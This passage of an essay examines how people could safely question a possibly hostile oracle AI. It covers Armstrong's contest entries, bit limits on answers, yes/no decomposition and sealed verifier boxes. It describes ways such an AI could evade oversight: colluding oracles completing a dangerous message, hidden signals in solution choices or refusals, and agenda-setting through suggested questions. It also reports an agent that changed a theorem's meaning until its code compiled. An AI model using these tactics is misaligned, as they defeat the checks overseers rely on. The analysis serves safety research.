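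Other entries have clear answers but no scoring rule. One asks the oracle "Can we trust you?" and another asks whether to release an AI that people already believe is aligned. A commenter objected that the second entry treats the oracle as a friendly AI "with a bad output cable". A friendly AI would tell the truth because it wanted to help, but Armstrong's oracle does so only if that earns it more reward. Since nobody can check whether the other AI is safe before releasing it, the oracle has no reason to answer honestly.

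These omissions are weak evidence that people cannot frame questions, because some entrants may have misread the rules. A week before the deadline, Armstrong complained in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (2019) that some entrants clearly hadn't understood how the oracles worked. One entrant revised a batch of proposals after Armstrong asked how the oracles would get their rewards, which suggests that people can learn the format quickly.

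The entrants were readers of AI safety forums, so they probably knew more about oracles than most people do, but less about earthquakes or prisons than the experts who would want to ask about them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, wrote five of the 17 complete proposals. Armstrong judged the contest alone. When Wei Dai asked him how capable an oracle to assume, he declined to specify. Nobody had an oracle to try the questions on, so the contest gives no evidence about how useful the answers would have been.

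### The crime finder and the plan critic

In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, posted in June 2020, Armstrong named Wei Dai and a user called William_S as joint winners of the low-bandwidth prize. Neither entry gives the episode a definite length.

Wei Dai proposed asking the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that someone is committing or planning. Each candidate answer combines a map coordinate with a kind of place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators search there, and if they find enough evidence, they search the suspects more intrusively. The oracle's reward depends on how serious a crime they uncover. Wei Dai suggested that this could support a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to prevent threats to humanity's survival.

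The person asking does not need a suspect, a motive or even a type of crime in mind, because investigators only have to recognise a crime when they find evidence of one. However, the scoring rule also favours crimes that are easier to expose, so conspirators who hide their plot carefully are less likely to be named. Suppose one plot has a seriousness of 100 and a search has a 30% chance of exposing it, while another has a seriousness of 40 and a 90% chance of exposure. The oracle's expected reward is 30 for the first and 36 for the second, so it names the less serious crime.

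William_S proposed using the oracle to criticise a plan for building a safe AI. People list lines of thought that might reveal a problem, such as open questions and ways the plan could fail. The oracle picks one, and people pick another at random. They spend a fixed period thinking about both and reward the oracle if they judge its choice more useful.

This is close to the research-funding example, with a few weeks of thought in place of a grant. People must still write the list, but they can include a line of thought without knowing where it leads. The question "How could the system behave differently once it knows nobody is watching?" might lead them to a fatal flaw none of them had seen. If no line on the list leads to the flaw, the oracle cannot help.

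William_S wanted judges to treat the discovery of a fatal flaw as very useful, but the oracle gets the same reward for any win. As in Armstrong's 2019 version of the funding example, it should therefore choose a line that is almost sure to win narrowly, rather than one that will probably lose but might expose a fatal flaw.

Most of the $300 for other ideas went to critics. Wei Dai had suggested reserving some money for good criticism. Armstrong gave $150 to a user called cousin_it for finding a flaw in using several oracles whose predictions overlap in time, and $50 to Paul Christiano for critiquing another entry.

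### Lists that nobody has to think up

The crime finder's list is far longer than anyone could write by hand, but a simple program could produce it from a map. Wei Dai used the same technique for a bug finder, in which the oracle tries to identify the most serious bug in a piece of software. Each candidate answer combines a location in the code with a type of bug, such as "buffer overflow" or "insecure cryptography". Experts search the location the oracle chooses for the type of bug it names, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a bug they find.

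The types of bug include "other", so the oracle can direct experts to a bug of a kind nobody has named. A list of line numbers covers every line in the program, whereas a doctor's list of causes can be incomplete without the doctor being able to tell.

Another entrant suggested splitting a set of proposals for making AI safe into paragraphs and asking the oracle which paragraph most deserves further thought. A team of researchers would study that paragraph for three months, and the oracle's reward would depend on how much progress they made compared with a sensible baseline. The chosen paragraph might contain a dangerous hidden assumption. William_S's critics would have to think of a line of inquiry that led to the assumption, but this method only requires someone to divide up the text.

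Wei Dai's most general entry, "Consequentialist", asks the oracle which course of action on a list will have the best consequences. He noted that it more or less includes all his other low-bandwidth entries. But people have to write the list themselves, while the more specific entries include a method for producing one. With those methods, people still have to choose the right thing to divide up, but that is much easier than thinking of the answer.

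But a recipe can easily produce a list too long to be safe. The table gives the selection bits for five contest entries, using illustrative sizes because the entries don't specify any.

| Proposal | What the oracle chooses among | Illustrative number of options | Selection bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan critic | Lines of thought that people have written | 64 | 6 |
| Paragraph to study | Paragraphs in a set of proposals | 1,000 | about 10 |
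| Bug finder | A million lines of code, with 4 types of bug | 4 million | about 22 |
| Crime finder | The world's land in 10-metre squares, with 16 kinds of place | 24 trillion | about 44 |
| Evacuation planner | Any combination of 1,000 neighbourhoods | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 |

In the last of these, also by Wei Dai, the oracle follows a one-sentence instruction to name the neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster. Choosing one neighbourhood out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, but choosing any combination of them takes 1,000 bits, enough to spell out more than 200 letters.

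Armstrong and O'Rourke used 5 bits as an example of a length someone might trust, and all five of these lists exceed it. The lists can still be safe if every item on them is harmless. People can read 64 lines of thought and remove any that worry them, but they cannot check that sending the police to each of 24 trillion places would be safe. Lists written by hand also stay short because writing them takes work, and using a program removes that limit.

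People can shorten a long list by narrowing what it covers. A crime finder for a single city of 1,000 square kilometres would need about 27 bits. A commenter on the bug finder pointed out that existing fault-locating software could reduce the bandwidth it needs. If such a tool narrowed the search from a million lines of code to a thousand, the oracle's choice would take 12 bits instead of 22. But the tool might exclude the line with the worst bug.

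An oracle that picks from a short list of actions can still do harm. In a comment on the "Consequentialist" entry, cousin_it imagined that a hostile AI is about to arise and that one of the listed actions would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle its maximum reward, the oracle has an incentive to recommend a different action. Every action on the list might look harmless, because the damage would come only from steering people away from the one they needed.

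### Recognising a good answer afterwards

These recipes produce candidates without anyone having to understand them, but people still need to be able to recognize a good answer. *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, a 2022 post on using a dangerous AI to help build a safe one, quotes Christiano's view that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Christiano was disagreeing with Yudkowsky, who, according to Christiano, doubts that people could verify an AI's contributions to alignment research.

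The contest entries suggest that some results are easier for people to check than others. Experts who find a buffer overflow can demonstrate it by crashing the program. Researchers who spend three months on a paragraph may feel they have made progress but have no way to test whether they have. The entrant who proposed this warned that the oracle would maximise apparent insight instead of actual insight. Armstrong replied that this would remain a problem until someone could measure actual insight.

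A more objective measure does not always help. One entry would have the oracle choose ingredients and proportions for a new material, then reward it based on the auction price of the patent rights. Donald Hobson, another user, pointed out that the oracle could name something obviously very dangerous and start a bidding war between governments.

In Wei Dai's "Overlooked Comment," the oracle picks the most overlooked comment on a forum where readers vote comments up or down. Judges score that comment along with a few random ones, without knowing which is which, and the oracle earns the difference between their score and the comment's actual vote total. This proposal has a subtler problem, because the oracle would earn 60 for a dull comment with −60 votes that judges think deserves 0, but only 35 for a brilliant one with 5 votes that they think deserves 40. Counting every negative total as zero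 would solve this.

A scoring rule can also leave the important part of an answer almost untested. In another entry, the oracle ranks a million experiments by how much practical knowledge they would yield. A program picks three at random, people carry them out, and independent experts rank the results. The oracle gets its reward if its ranking of the three matches the experts'. The program reveals the oracle's top ten experiments only afterwards, so that nobody's enthusiasm for them can affect the results.

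That precaution is sensible, but there is only about a 0.003% chance that any of the oracle's ten favourites will be among the three experiments people test, so it could fill its top ten with bad or dangerous experiments and lose almost none of its expected reward. Those ten names also convey about 178 bits.

Scoring is easiest when the answer concerns an event that people will observe anyway and cannot influence. One entry asks whether an earthquake of a given size will strike a given area within a given time. The oracle gets nothing for "no". For "yes", it gets 1/*p* − 1 if the earthquake happens and −1 if it doesn't, where *p* is a threshold chosen by the user. If the oracle thinks the probability of an earthquake is *q*, its expected reward for "yes" is

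*q*(1/*p* − 1) − (1 − *q*) = *q*/*p* − 1,

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *p*. The oracle therefore answers "yes" when the probability exceeds the user's threshold. If an evacuation is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 10%, a correct warning should earn 9 and a false alarm should cost 1. The user needs to know how much an evacuation costs and how much harm it would prevent, but needs no knowledge of geology.

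### Pointing to an answer and stating it

The bug finder can direct an expert to line 48,210 without explaining what is wrong with it. Pointing to an answer takes far fewer bits than stating it, because the code already contains the details. According to *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested asking an oracle to explain any significant flaw in an AI design in twenty words or less. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, twenty words could carry up to about 266 bits, though far fewer if they have to make sense. Pointing to one of a thousand paragraphs in the design would take only about 10 bits.

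The expert who receives the shorter answer has more work to do. An expert may find a false statement within minutes of reading the right paragraph. If the paragraph is true but relies on an assumption that fails years later, the expert could reread it many times and conclude that the oracle was wrong.

Some flaws have no single location. Two parts of a program can each be correct but fail when they run together, and pointing to both takes twice as many bits as pointing to one. A plan can also fail because of something it omits. The oracle could point to the paragraph where the missing material belongs, but readers would have to work out what that material was. For omissions, William_S's list of questions would probably work better than a list of paragraphs.

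After the contest closed, the user John Maxwell suggested a way for the oracle to point to a flaw that nobody has described. It would highlight lines in an AI design and up to three paragraphs from a huge collection of research papers and forum posts that together come closest to identifying the problem. It could also attach a hint from a fixed list, such as "this is just an analogy". Maxwell reasoned that a new flaw will probably resemble a known problem, but that nobody can keep all the known problems in mind.

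This would let the oracle convey something close to a new idea by combining old ones, but it would take many more bits. If the collection held 50 million paragraphs, choosing three would take about 74 bits, not counting any highlighted lines or hint. With enough highlights, the oracle could pick out individual words and write any message.

A list of existing writing can also contain ideas that are new only to the person asking. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, two years before Darwin published his own theory of heredity, pangenesis, but few scientists noticed their importance until 1900. Suppose Darwin had asked an oracle which scientific article in print would most help him understand heredity. The oracle could have picked out Mendel's from a million articles using 20 bits. Darwin could have asked this without thinking of Mendel's theory himself, as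 long as he suspected that someone had written something better than his own.

Getting the oracle to choose Mendel's article would have been harder. A panel of leading biologists judging the answer after a year might have failed to see its value, as most of Mendel's readers did. An oracle that predicted this would have named an article the panel would prefer. A test of whether the article helped people predict the results of new plant crosses would have suited Mendel's theory much better than the panel's opinion.

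Lists can even include things that do not exist yet, but only if people know what ingredients to make them from. The entry about new materials could have led to a material that nobody had ever made, because the oracle would have chosen its ingredients from a list of elements and compounds.

The doctors who had never heard of vitamins could have used an oracle in a similar way, by listing every food in the market, asking which one would save the most beriberi patients, and scoring the answer by the number who recovered. An oracle could have named rice bran, which would have given them a cure and a good clue to the cause without anyone having to think of a vitamin. But the oracle could not have picked "a substance the body needs in tiny amounts", because that is not a food and would not have been on the list. A program could include that explanation by listing every possible text of 1,000 characters,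 but choosing among those texts would take about 7,000 bits, and the oracle would in effect be writing the answer itself.

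## Breaking a hard problem into yes/no questions

People could get a 1,000-character explanation from an oracle that only answers yes or no by asking it about 7,000 questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in their 2012 paper that limiting an oracle's output does not limit what people can ask, because they can break a complex question into yes-or-no ones. This is the strongest reply to the claim that an oracle's users must think of the answers themselves.

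In the simplest version, the user treats the answer as a string of zeros and ones, which is how a computer stores any text. To read a text of *n* bits, the user asks "is the first bit 1?", then "is the second bit 1?", and so on, *n* times. The questions are the same whatever the subject, and the user doesn't need to know in advance what the text contains.

But the questions have to be about a definite text. If doctors asked for the first bit of the best explanation of beriberi, the oracle would have to choose among many acceptable explanations, each with many possible wordings. The doctors also couldn't score that bit when they received it, because a single bit of an explanation is neither right nor wrong. The method works much better when a machine can test the finished answer.

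### A solution that the asker never thought of

Suppose a funder can back any combination of four projects, subject to five rules. The funder must back A or B, or both. B needs data from C, and so does A. C needs equipment that D will build. B and D need the same laboratory, so they cannot both go ahead. In logical notation, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the rules are

(A ∨ B) ∧ (¬B ∨ C) ∧ (¬A ∨ C) ∧ (¬C ∨ D) ∧ (¬B ∨ ¬D).

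The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any choice of true or false for each letter makes such a formula true. An oracle that solves it answers only yes or no, but *Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2011) gives the standard routine for finding a combination that works, which is to settle one letter at a time and ask again.

| The funder asks whether the rules allow | Answer | What the funder then does |
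|---|---|---|
| any combination at all | Yes | Carries on |
| a combination without A | No | Backs A |
| one with A but without B | Yes | Leaves out B |
| one with A but without B or C | No | Backs C |
| one with A and C but without B or D | No | Backs D |

The funder ends up with A, C and D without having to work out why the second answer is "no", and can check the result against the five rules. The answer is "no" because leaving out A would force the funder to back B, which needs C, which needs D, which clashes with B.

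With four projects, the funder could have tried all 16 combinations. With 300 projects there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the routine still takes at most 301 questions.

Katz proves that similar routines exist for all NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in the class NP. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, adds a way to find the best solution, not just a valid one. To plan the cheapest tour of a set of cities, for example, the user first finds the lowest cost by repeatedly halving the range of possible costs, then works out the route. If the cost is a whole number below a million, the first stage takes 20 questions.

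The user does have to ask about parts of the answer. A computer can quickly tell that a large number has factors without finding them, and Katz notes that researchers do not expect this to help find the factors. The user could find one by asking whether the number has a factor below some limit, then moving the limit after each answer. A 600-digit number would take about 1,000 questions.

So splitting problems like these doesn't require insight. Each question follows mechanically from the previous answers, so even someone in Bromberger's b-predicament, who cannot conceive of the right answer, can obtain it. The funder has to supply only the rules, but they must be exact, because "can we succeed without A?" would give the oracle nothing definite to test.

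### Safe answers that add up to a dangerous one

Many short answers add up to a long message, which the limit on the oracle's output was meant to prevent. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. Each oracle can give only 32 different messages, but the two together can give 1,024, and some of those could be dangerous even if each half is harmless on its own.

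If two oracles each give half of an answer, and people cannot check the first half until they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message for the other to complete. Both have an incentive to do this if the message would get them released. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend checking the first oracle's answer, rewarding that oracle and shutting it down, all before consulting the second.

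The beriberi doctors could follow this advice if exactly one of 1,024 foods cured the disease. They would sort the foods into 32 groups of 32, ask the first oracle to name a group, and add every food in that group to some patients' diets. If the patients recovered, the second oracle would name one food from the group, and the doctors would test that food alone, finding the cure in two trials.

Splitting the problem into yes-or-no questions would be less useful. The doctors could ask the oracle ten times whether the cure was in one half of the remaining foods, and check each answer by feeding patients that half. But those ten trials would identify the food without the oracle. An oracle saves work only when an answer is easier to check than to find, and an experiment that checks a yes-or-no answer often answers the question by itself.

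Many answers can't be checked in pieces. People can rarely test the first half of a plan or computer program on its own, so they have to wait for the rest before they can tell whether the oracle was helping.

### A checker inside the box

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022) proposes a way to check every bit as it arrives. The post suggests that people might be able to carry out a pivotal act, one that would stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, with the help of an AI they do not trust. As in Alice's last design, the AI shares a sealed box with a verifier, and only the verifier's verdict gets out. When the funder asks whether any combination works without B, the AI supports a "yes" by showing the verifier a complete combination without B. Nobody outside the box sees the combination.

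A "no" is harder to support, because there is no combination to show. An AI that can give a false "no" can influence which solution people reach. Suppose project A no longer needs data from C. The funder could then back A alone, A with D, or A with C and D. Honest answers would lead to A alone, since the routine always tries leaving a project out first. If the AI falsely said that the funder could not leave out C, the funder would back A, C and D. That combination also obeys every rule, so a final check would not expose the lie. A large problem can have so many valid solutions that the AI could hide a long message in its choice of one.

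The post's remedy is an interactive proof, in which the verifier tests the AI with random challenges. For example, a colour-blind person can test a friend's claim that two pens, one red and one green, are different colours. The colour-blind person hides the pens, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the pens looked identical to everyone, the friend could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. Computer scientists have proved that a verifier using random challenges can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

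This covers the "no" answers too. People can therefore ask for the shortest solution, and for the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. Only one answer fits that description, so the AI has nothing to choose. Even a million-bit answer would contain no message from the AI, because the question would determine every bit. The solution could still be harmful if people specified the wrong thing.

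The scheme is demanding because an AI might find a solution easily but be unable to show that no shorter one exists. The post also leaves open how much extra work the interactive proofs would take.

The AI can also refuse to answer. The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle, because an AI could steer people by withholding answers, much as an oracle could by repeatedly answering "undetermined". It suggests fixing the series of questions in advance and abandoning an AI that seems to be holding back. The second precaution can help a great deal. Over 1,000 questions, the AI can send up to 1,000 bits through its pattern of refusals if people carry on after each one, but just under 10 bits if they stop for good at the first, because it then controls only where the series ends. However, this rule would also end the series when an honest AI met a question it couldn't answer.

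In the comments, a reader objects that the box would not be very useful. People could learn that some design meets their specification for a nanotechnology system, but finding the design might still be extremely hard. The author replies that people could extract the whole design by repeatedly narrowing the possibilities.

The reply is correct if people can ask enough questions. Mathematicians would have learned little from a single "yes" about the Riemann hypothesis, but they could have gone on to ask whether there was a proof beginning with a particular character, and then with a particular pair of characters. If the lines of Alpöge's 17-million-line proof average 40 characters of 7 bits each, reading it out would take about 4.8 billion questions, or 150 years at one per second. The later version of 76,000 lines would take about eight months. A program could ask the questions much faster.

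The post is more doubtful about what people would ask for. It considers theorem proving, software design and finding security flaws pretty clearly possible, but probably not enough for a pivotal act. It says a nanotechnology design would clearly be enough, but leaves open whether anyone could write the specification. According to the post, the main obstacle is that nobody has yet put the questions people want answered into mathematical form. With this method, people don't have to think of candidate answers, but they do have to write down exactly what would count as one, and that seems hardest for the answers they want most.

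### Errors in writing the test

Mathematics is the best place to see how hard this is, because mathematicians' questions are already unusually precise and can still change meaning when someone translates them into Lean. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a textbook statement that any collection of matrices closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. Lean's library, Mathlib, assigns an "inverse" of zero to any matrix that does not have one. In the Lean version, a collection containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions but lacks the identity. An honest oracle would have reported that the Lean version was false, although the textbook statement was true.

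A faulty statement can also be true for the wrong reason. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about a process that resembles a gambler's winnings in a series of fair games. The original Lean version required the winnings from each round to be known before the round began. If the result of a fair game is known in advance, the winnings can only be zero, so the theorem covered only gamblers who never won or lost anything. A perfect oracle would have confirmed that this theorem was provable, but that answer would have been worthless. The project's developers later corrected the condition.

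Such errors are hard to spot because much of a statement's meaning lies in definitions stored elsewhere. In one Lean project on Brownian motion, the main theorem depends on 227 items. A tool that selects the items affecting the theorem's meaning reduced them to 14, which people still have to read. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges that one of the company's recent formal proofs omits a condition stated in the accompanying manuscript, that a certain shape be two-dimensional.

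Qiu and colleagues collected 197 formal statements from 18 projects and found that 110 did not match their sources. They had searched the projects' histories for likely mistakes, so the share of mismatches doesn't show how common such errors are. The best of six AI models judged 82.7% of the statements correctly. Another model had proposed the labels used for scoring, and a person had reviewed the uncertain cases.

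Zhang and colleagues measured how often AI models make such errors themselves, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced Lean code that compiled for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the gap was due to real translation errors.

The agent could read Lean's error messages and try again. Averaged over several versions of the agent, this feedback raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points came from statements that the judges rejected. The agent had often kept editing until the code compiled, changing what the statement meant in the process.

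The same kind of feedback is far more helpful when someone else has written the statement to be proved. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on proving 341 theorems in Lean. Experts with at least a PhD wrote the formal statements, and other experts checked them. On a sample of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 when it could check its work in Lean, and only 4 when it could not. Lean's replies include error messages, so they convey more than a yes or no. The result is still good evidence that many small, exact answers can help a solver finish a hard problem, though those answers do not show whether it was the right problem to solve.

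Newer models make far fewer translation errors. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted on the first attempt, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. Zhang and colleagues used two AI models to review the 54 rejected translations that had compiled, and attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the models may have seen these public textbooks in training, so their true error rate could be higher. Still, for textbook mathematics, an AI can now do most of the work of writing the question.

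That helps an oracle's users only if they can trust the translator. An oracle that wrote its own specification could include an error that suited it, so people would need to either have a separate system write the specification or check the oracle's version themselves.

### Whether precise answers make more questions precise

In the discussion of Christiano's *Asking Precise Questions*, one commenter conjectured that past some tipping point, answers to precise questions will be enough to make more questions precise. According to another comment, someone with unlimited use of the box could ask questions that help formalize increasingly complex ideas. If this is right, the difficulty of writing specifications is temporary, because people could start with the few questions they can already state and use the answers to state harder ones.

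Formal mathematics does grow in roughly this way. Nobody could ask a machine about the Riemann hypothesis until someone had defined Riemann's function in a form the machine could use. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that did this for Mathlib. The project also produced a formal statement of the hypothesis and a proof of Dirichlet's theorem, an older result about primes in evenly spaced sequences. The definitions remain in the library for anyone who wants to ask another question about these functions.

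AI models have begun to do this work. In *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), an AI agent translated the definitions, theorems and proofs of a probability textbook. GPT-6 Astra proved 281 of Arnal and colleagues' 341 theorems. Answering these precise questions often produced new formal vocabulary, as the model introduced its own definitions in 73.3% of those proofs.

But those definitions were tools for reaching a target that experts had already stated. An odd definition does no harm inside a valid proof, because Lean still checks that the proof establishes the target. Once people use the same definition to pose a new question, someone has to check what it means. The existing vocabulary also limits what people ask. Hard problems submitted to Lean's public leaderboard for AI should be ones that people can state mostly with Mathlib's current definitions, plus perhaps a page of extra setup.

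An oracle could help with some of the checking. To test the theorem about fair games, someone could have asked whether it allowed any winnings other than zero. The answer would have exposed the error, but only if someone thought to ask.

Comparing two translations takes less insight. If two people translate the same statement independently, they can ask an oracle whether the versions are logically equivalent, and a "no" means that at least one is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with 183 pairs of accepted translations. Their software proved that 113 pairs were equivalent, including 67 in which the two versions were written differently. It timed out or found no proof for the rest, which a stronger system could probably settle. This method is the best evidence for the conjecture, because the answer to a precise question improves a specification without anyone having to guess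 where the error lies. The comparison can't reveal a misunderstanding that both translators share.

Almost all of this record starts from statements that were already precise enough for mathematicians. Translating them into Lean is much easier than defining a safe AI or a successful research project, which have no textbook definition to compare a formal version with. A tipping point in mathematics might not make these concepts any easier to formalize.

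Suppose two members of a foundation each write a formal definition of a successful project. They could ask a yes-or-no oracle whether the definitions ever disagree. If they do, further questions could identify, one bit at a time, a project that succeeds under one definition and fails under the other. This would be useful because neither member may have thought of such a case, but they would still have to decide whether to fund it.

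## Letting the oracle suggest the question

The foundation's two members would have less to do if the oracle suggested what to ask. An oracle that can pick the best of a million projects can presumably also pick the question about them that would teach its users the most. Alice raises a similar idea in the last exchange of Yudkowsky's dialogue. She asks whether her sealed box could also suggest theorems, and perhaps show people the form of a tiling agent, an AI that can build successors and trust them to keep its goals.

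Bob answers that the box would then have "a rich output channel" and many ways to influence how people design AI. He worries that its outline of a design would contain some deadly trick of decision theory. His colleagues have already found several possible tricks, such as Pascal's mugging, in which an agent bases its decisions on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

Alice's verifier would not catch this, because it checks only that a proof is valid. Suppose the box can prove a thousand theorems about AI designs, and ten of them, though true, make a dangerous design look safe. People who picked a theorem at random would get a misleading one 1% of the time, but a hostile box that picked for them would give them one every time.

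### Asking for a list of questions

One entrant in Armstrong's 2019 contest wanted to ask every type of oracle for an ordered list of the questions people should ask it. The entrant reasoned that only the oracle knows what it knows, so anyone who chooses a different question assumes they know better than the oracle. In a refined version, people would ask the oracle for the questions that would best serve a weighted list of values.

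A reply in *Contest* points out that a hostile oracle can harm people directly or get them to do something that gives it more openings later. Security researchers call these openings together the attack surface. A list of questions enlarges it, because the oracle's output in one episode determines what people ask in the next. The oracle could suggest a question today because one of the possible answers would be useful to it tomorrow. Armstrong's design separates the episodes to prevent this, but the entry links them again by letting the oracle suggest questions.

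Another reply says that a low-bandwidth oracle needs options to choose from, so somebody still has to write the questions. It also asks how people would reward a counterfactual oracle for a list they never see.

It is also hard to reward a low-bandwidth oracle for suggesting a question. A question is neither right nor wrong, so people have to ask it, act on the answer and judge the result before they can give the reward, and the episode has to last that long. If the reward is just the score of the eventual answer, the oracle does best by suggesting an easy question. It would score 1 for a trivial question that it is sure to answer correctly, but only 0.6 on average for an important one that it would get right 60% of the time.

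People could instead compare the oracle's question with a random one, as in the research-funding example, but that doubles the work and requires a list of questions to draw from.

### Counting the bits

A question menu provides such a list. Suppose people write 16 questions and give each one 8 permitted answers. The oracle uses 4 selection bits to pick a question and 3 bits to pick an answer, so it can send 7 bits in all. That is more than the 5 bits Armstrong and O'Rourke used as an example of a safe length, but it allows only 128 pairs of question and answer. People can read all of them beforehand and consider what they would do after each.

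Another contest entrant proposed asking the oracle which question would help people create safe AI, and allowing it up to 100 words to answer. An answer that long could carry far more than 7 bits. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated how much information English text contains by having people guess it one letter at a time, since a letter that is easy to guess carries little information. With the previous 100 letters in view, the guesser was right on the first try 80 times out of 100. Shannon concluded that each character, counting spaces, carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. At his average of 4.5 letters per word, 100 words with their spaces come to about 550 characters and carry roughly 330 to 715 bits.

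Language models can now do the guessing. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) used four such models and obtained estimates within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters. The estimates kept falling slowly as the text given to the models grew to about 10,000 characters. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives a figure equivalent to 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, or about 510 to 680 bits for 100 words.

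| What the oracle chooses | Selection bits |
|---|---|
| One of 8 answers to a question that people chose | 3 |
| One of 16 human-written questions, then one of 8 answers | 7 |
| One of a million human-written questions, then one of 8 answers | about 23 |
| An order for all 16 questions, then one of 8 answers | about 47 |
| A question of 100 words, then one of 8 answers | about 330 to 720 |

The contest entry asked for an ordered list. Ranking 16 questions takes about 44 bits, even when people write the questions, because there are about 21 trillion possible orders. Naming only the best question takes 4 bits and conveys most of what the users need. A menu would need about 10⁹⁹ questions to give the oracle as much choice as it has in writing 100 words.

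Shannon's estimates are for ordinary text. If an oracle could use any sequence of letters and spaces, 550 characters would carry about 2,600 bits. The lower figures are roughly what it could send while still sounding natural.

But a reader takes in much less than this. Sivan and Tsodyks (2024), in *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*, argue that people communicate in clauses and usually ignore the exact phrasing, so they measure bits of meaning per clause instead of bits per character. This suggests, as a partial safeguard, having a simple, trusted program reword the oracle's question before anyone reads it. Rewording would destroy most codes hidden in the choice of words, but it would preserve the meaning, which is where the trick that worries Bob would be.

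### Setting the agenda

A few bits can do a lot of harm if the oracle uses them to choose the question, because the question determines which answers are possible. Political scientists have studied the power to choose the question in committees, where it belongs to whoever sets the agenda.

Suppose the three members of a funding board are considering four plans. One member ranks them A, D, B, C, another B, C, A, D, and the last C, A, D, B. The board currently favours A. The chair asks whether C would be better than A, then whether B would be better than C, and finally whether D would be better than B. Each time, two of the three say yes. The board has now adopted D, although all three members prefer A to D.

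Everyone voted honestly. The chair only chose the order in which to propose three plans, which takes 2.6 bits.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 how widely this can happen. Suppose proposals differ in at least two respects, such as cost and location, and voters prefer proposals closer to their own ideal. Unless one proposal can beat or tie every other, which is rare, a chair can find a series of majority votes that leads from any proposal to any other. The chair must know what the voters want, and the voters must judge each pair of proposals without looking ahead. A very capable oracle might know its users well enough to steer them the same way by choosing each next question.

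The board could protect itself by always finishing with a vote between the final plan and the original one, which would restore A in the example. A single user with consistent preferences is safe from this kind of manipulation, because if they prefer A to D, no series of changes they consider improvements will take them from A to D.

But one badly chosen question can mislead a single user too. In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed how much an official can gain by making voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose a city spends $60 million on its schools, and a voter would prefer $100 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. An official who wants the largest possible budget asks whether the city should spend $139 million instead, without offering $100 million as an option. The voter says yes, because $139 million is $39 million too much and $60 million is $40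 million too little.

If the city had been spending only $20 million, the official could have obtained $179 million, because people will accept a worse proposal when their current situation is worse.

An oracle that writes the questions could do this to its users without saying anything false. It might suggest asking whether a certain plan is better than doing nothing, and the correct answer might be yes. People who feared an imminent catastrophe would accept almost any plan that was better than doing nothing, even if a much better one existed. Having a perfectly honest second oracle answer the question would not help them. They would be better protected if they wrote the alternatives themselves and asked which was best.

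A suggested question can also do harm before anyone answers it because, like a published prediction, it can be self-fulfilling. If a famous oracle suggested asking when depositors would lose confidence in a particular bank, some of them might withdraw their money.

### Experiments with suggestions

Search engines and writing assistants already suggest what people might ask or say, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

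In a 2024 paper on the "search suggestion effect", Robert Epstein and colleagues reported that a search engine could turn an even split among undecided voters into roughly 90 to 10 by withholding negative suggestions about one candidate. This works because people are much more likely to click on negative suggestions than on others. The searches were simulated, and a real campaign would expose voters to many other influences, so the figure is probably far too high for an election. But an oracle could do something similar by leaving an awkward question off a list.

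In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant set up to argue for one side. These participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey had shifted in the same direction.

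*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect. Suggestions received while writing influenced people more than similar arguments read as ordinary text. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) cites several more studies in which autocomplete influenced what people thought or did.

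*Reactive Writers* (2026) helps explain how this happens. Its participants also wrote about social media with an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. They began to evaluate and elaborate on those suggestions instead of searching their memories for ideas. Oracle users could fall into the same habit and stop thinking of their own questions.

These experiments are only a rough guide to oracles. The writers saw many suggestions while composing an essay, whereas an oracle's user might see a single question. The assistants also had a fixed bias, while a hostile oracle might adapt to each person. The assistants influenced writers through machine-written text, so the results are a stronger argument against free-text suggestions than against a menu written by colleagues. With either method, users can protect their own ideas with little effort by writing down what they would ask before they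 see the oracle's suggestions.

### How much harm a menu can do

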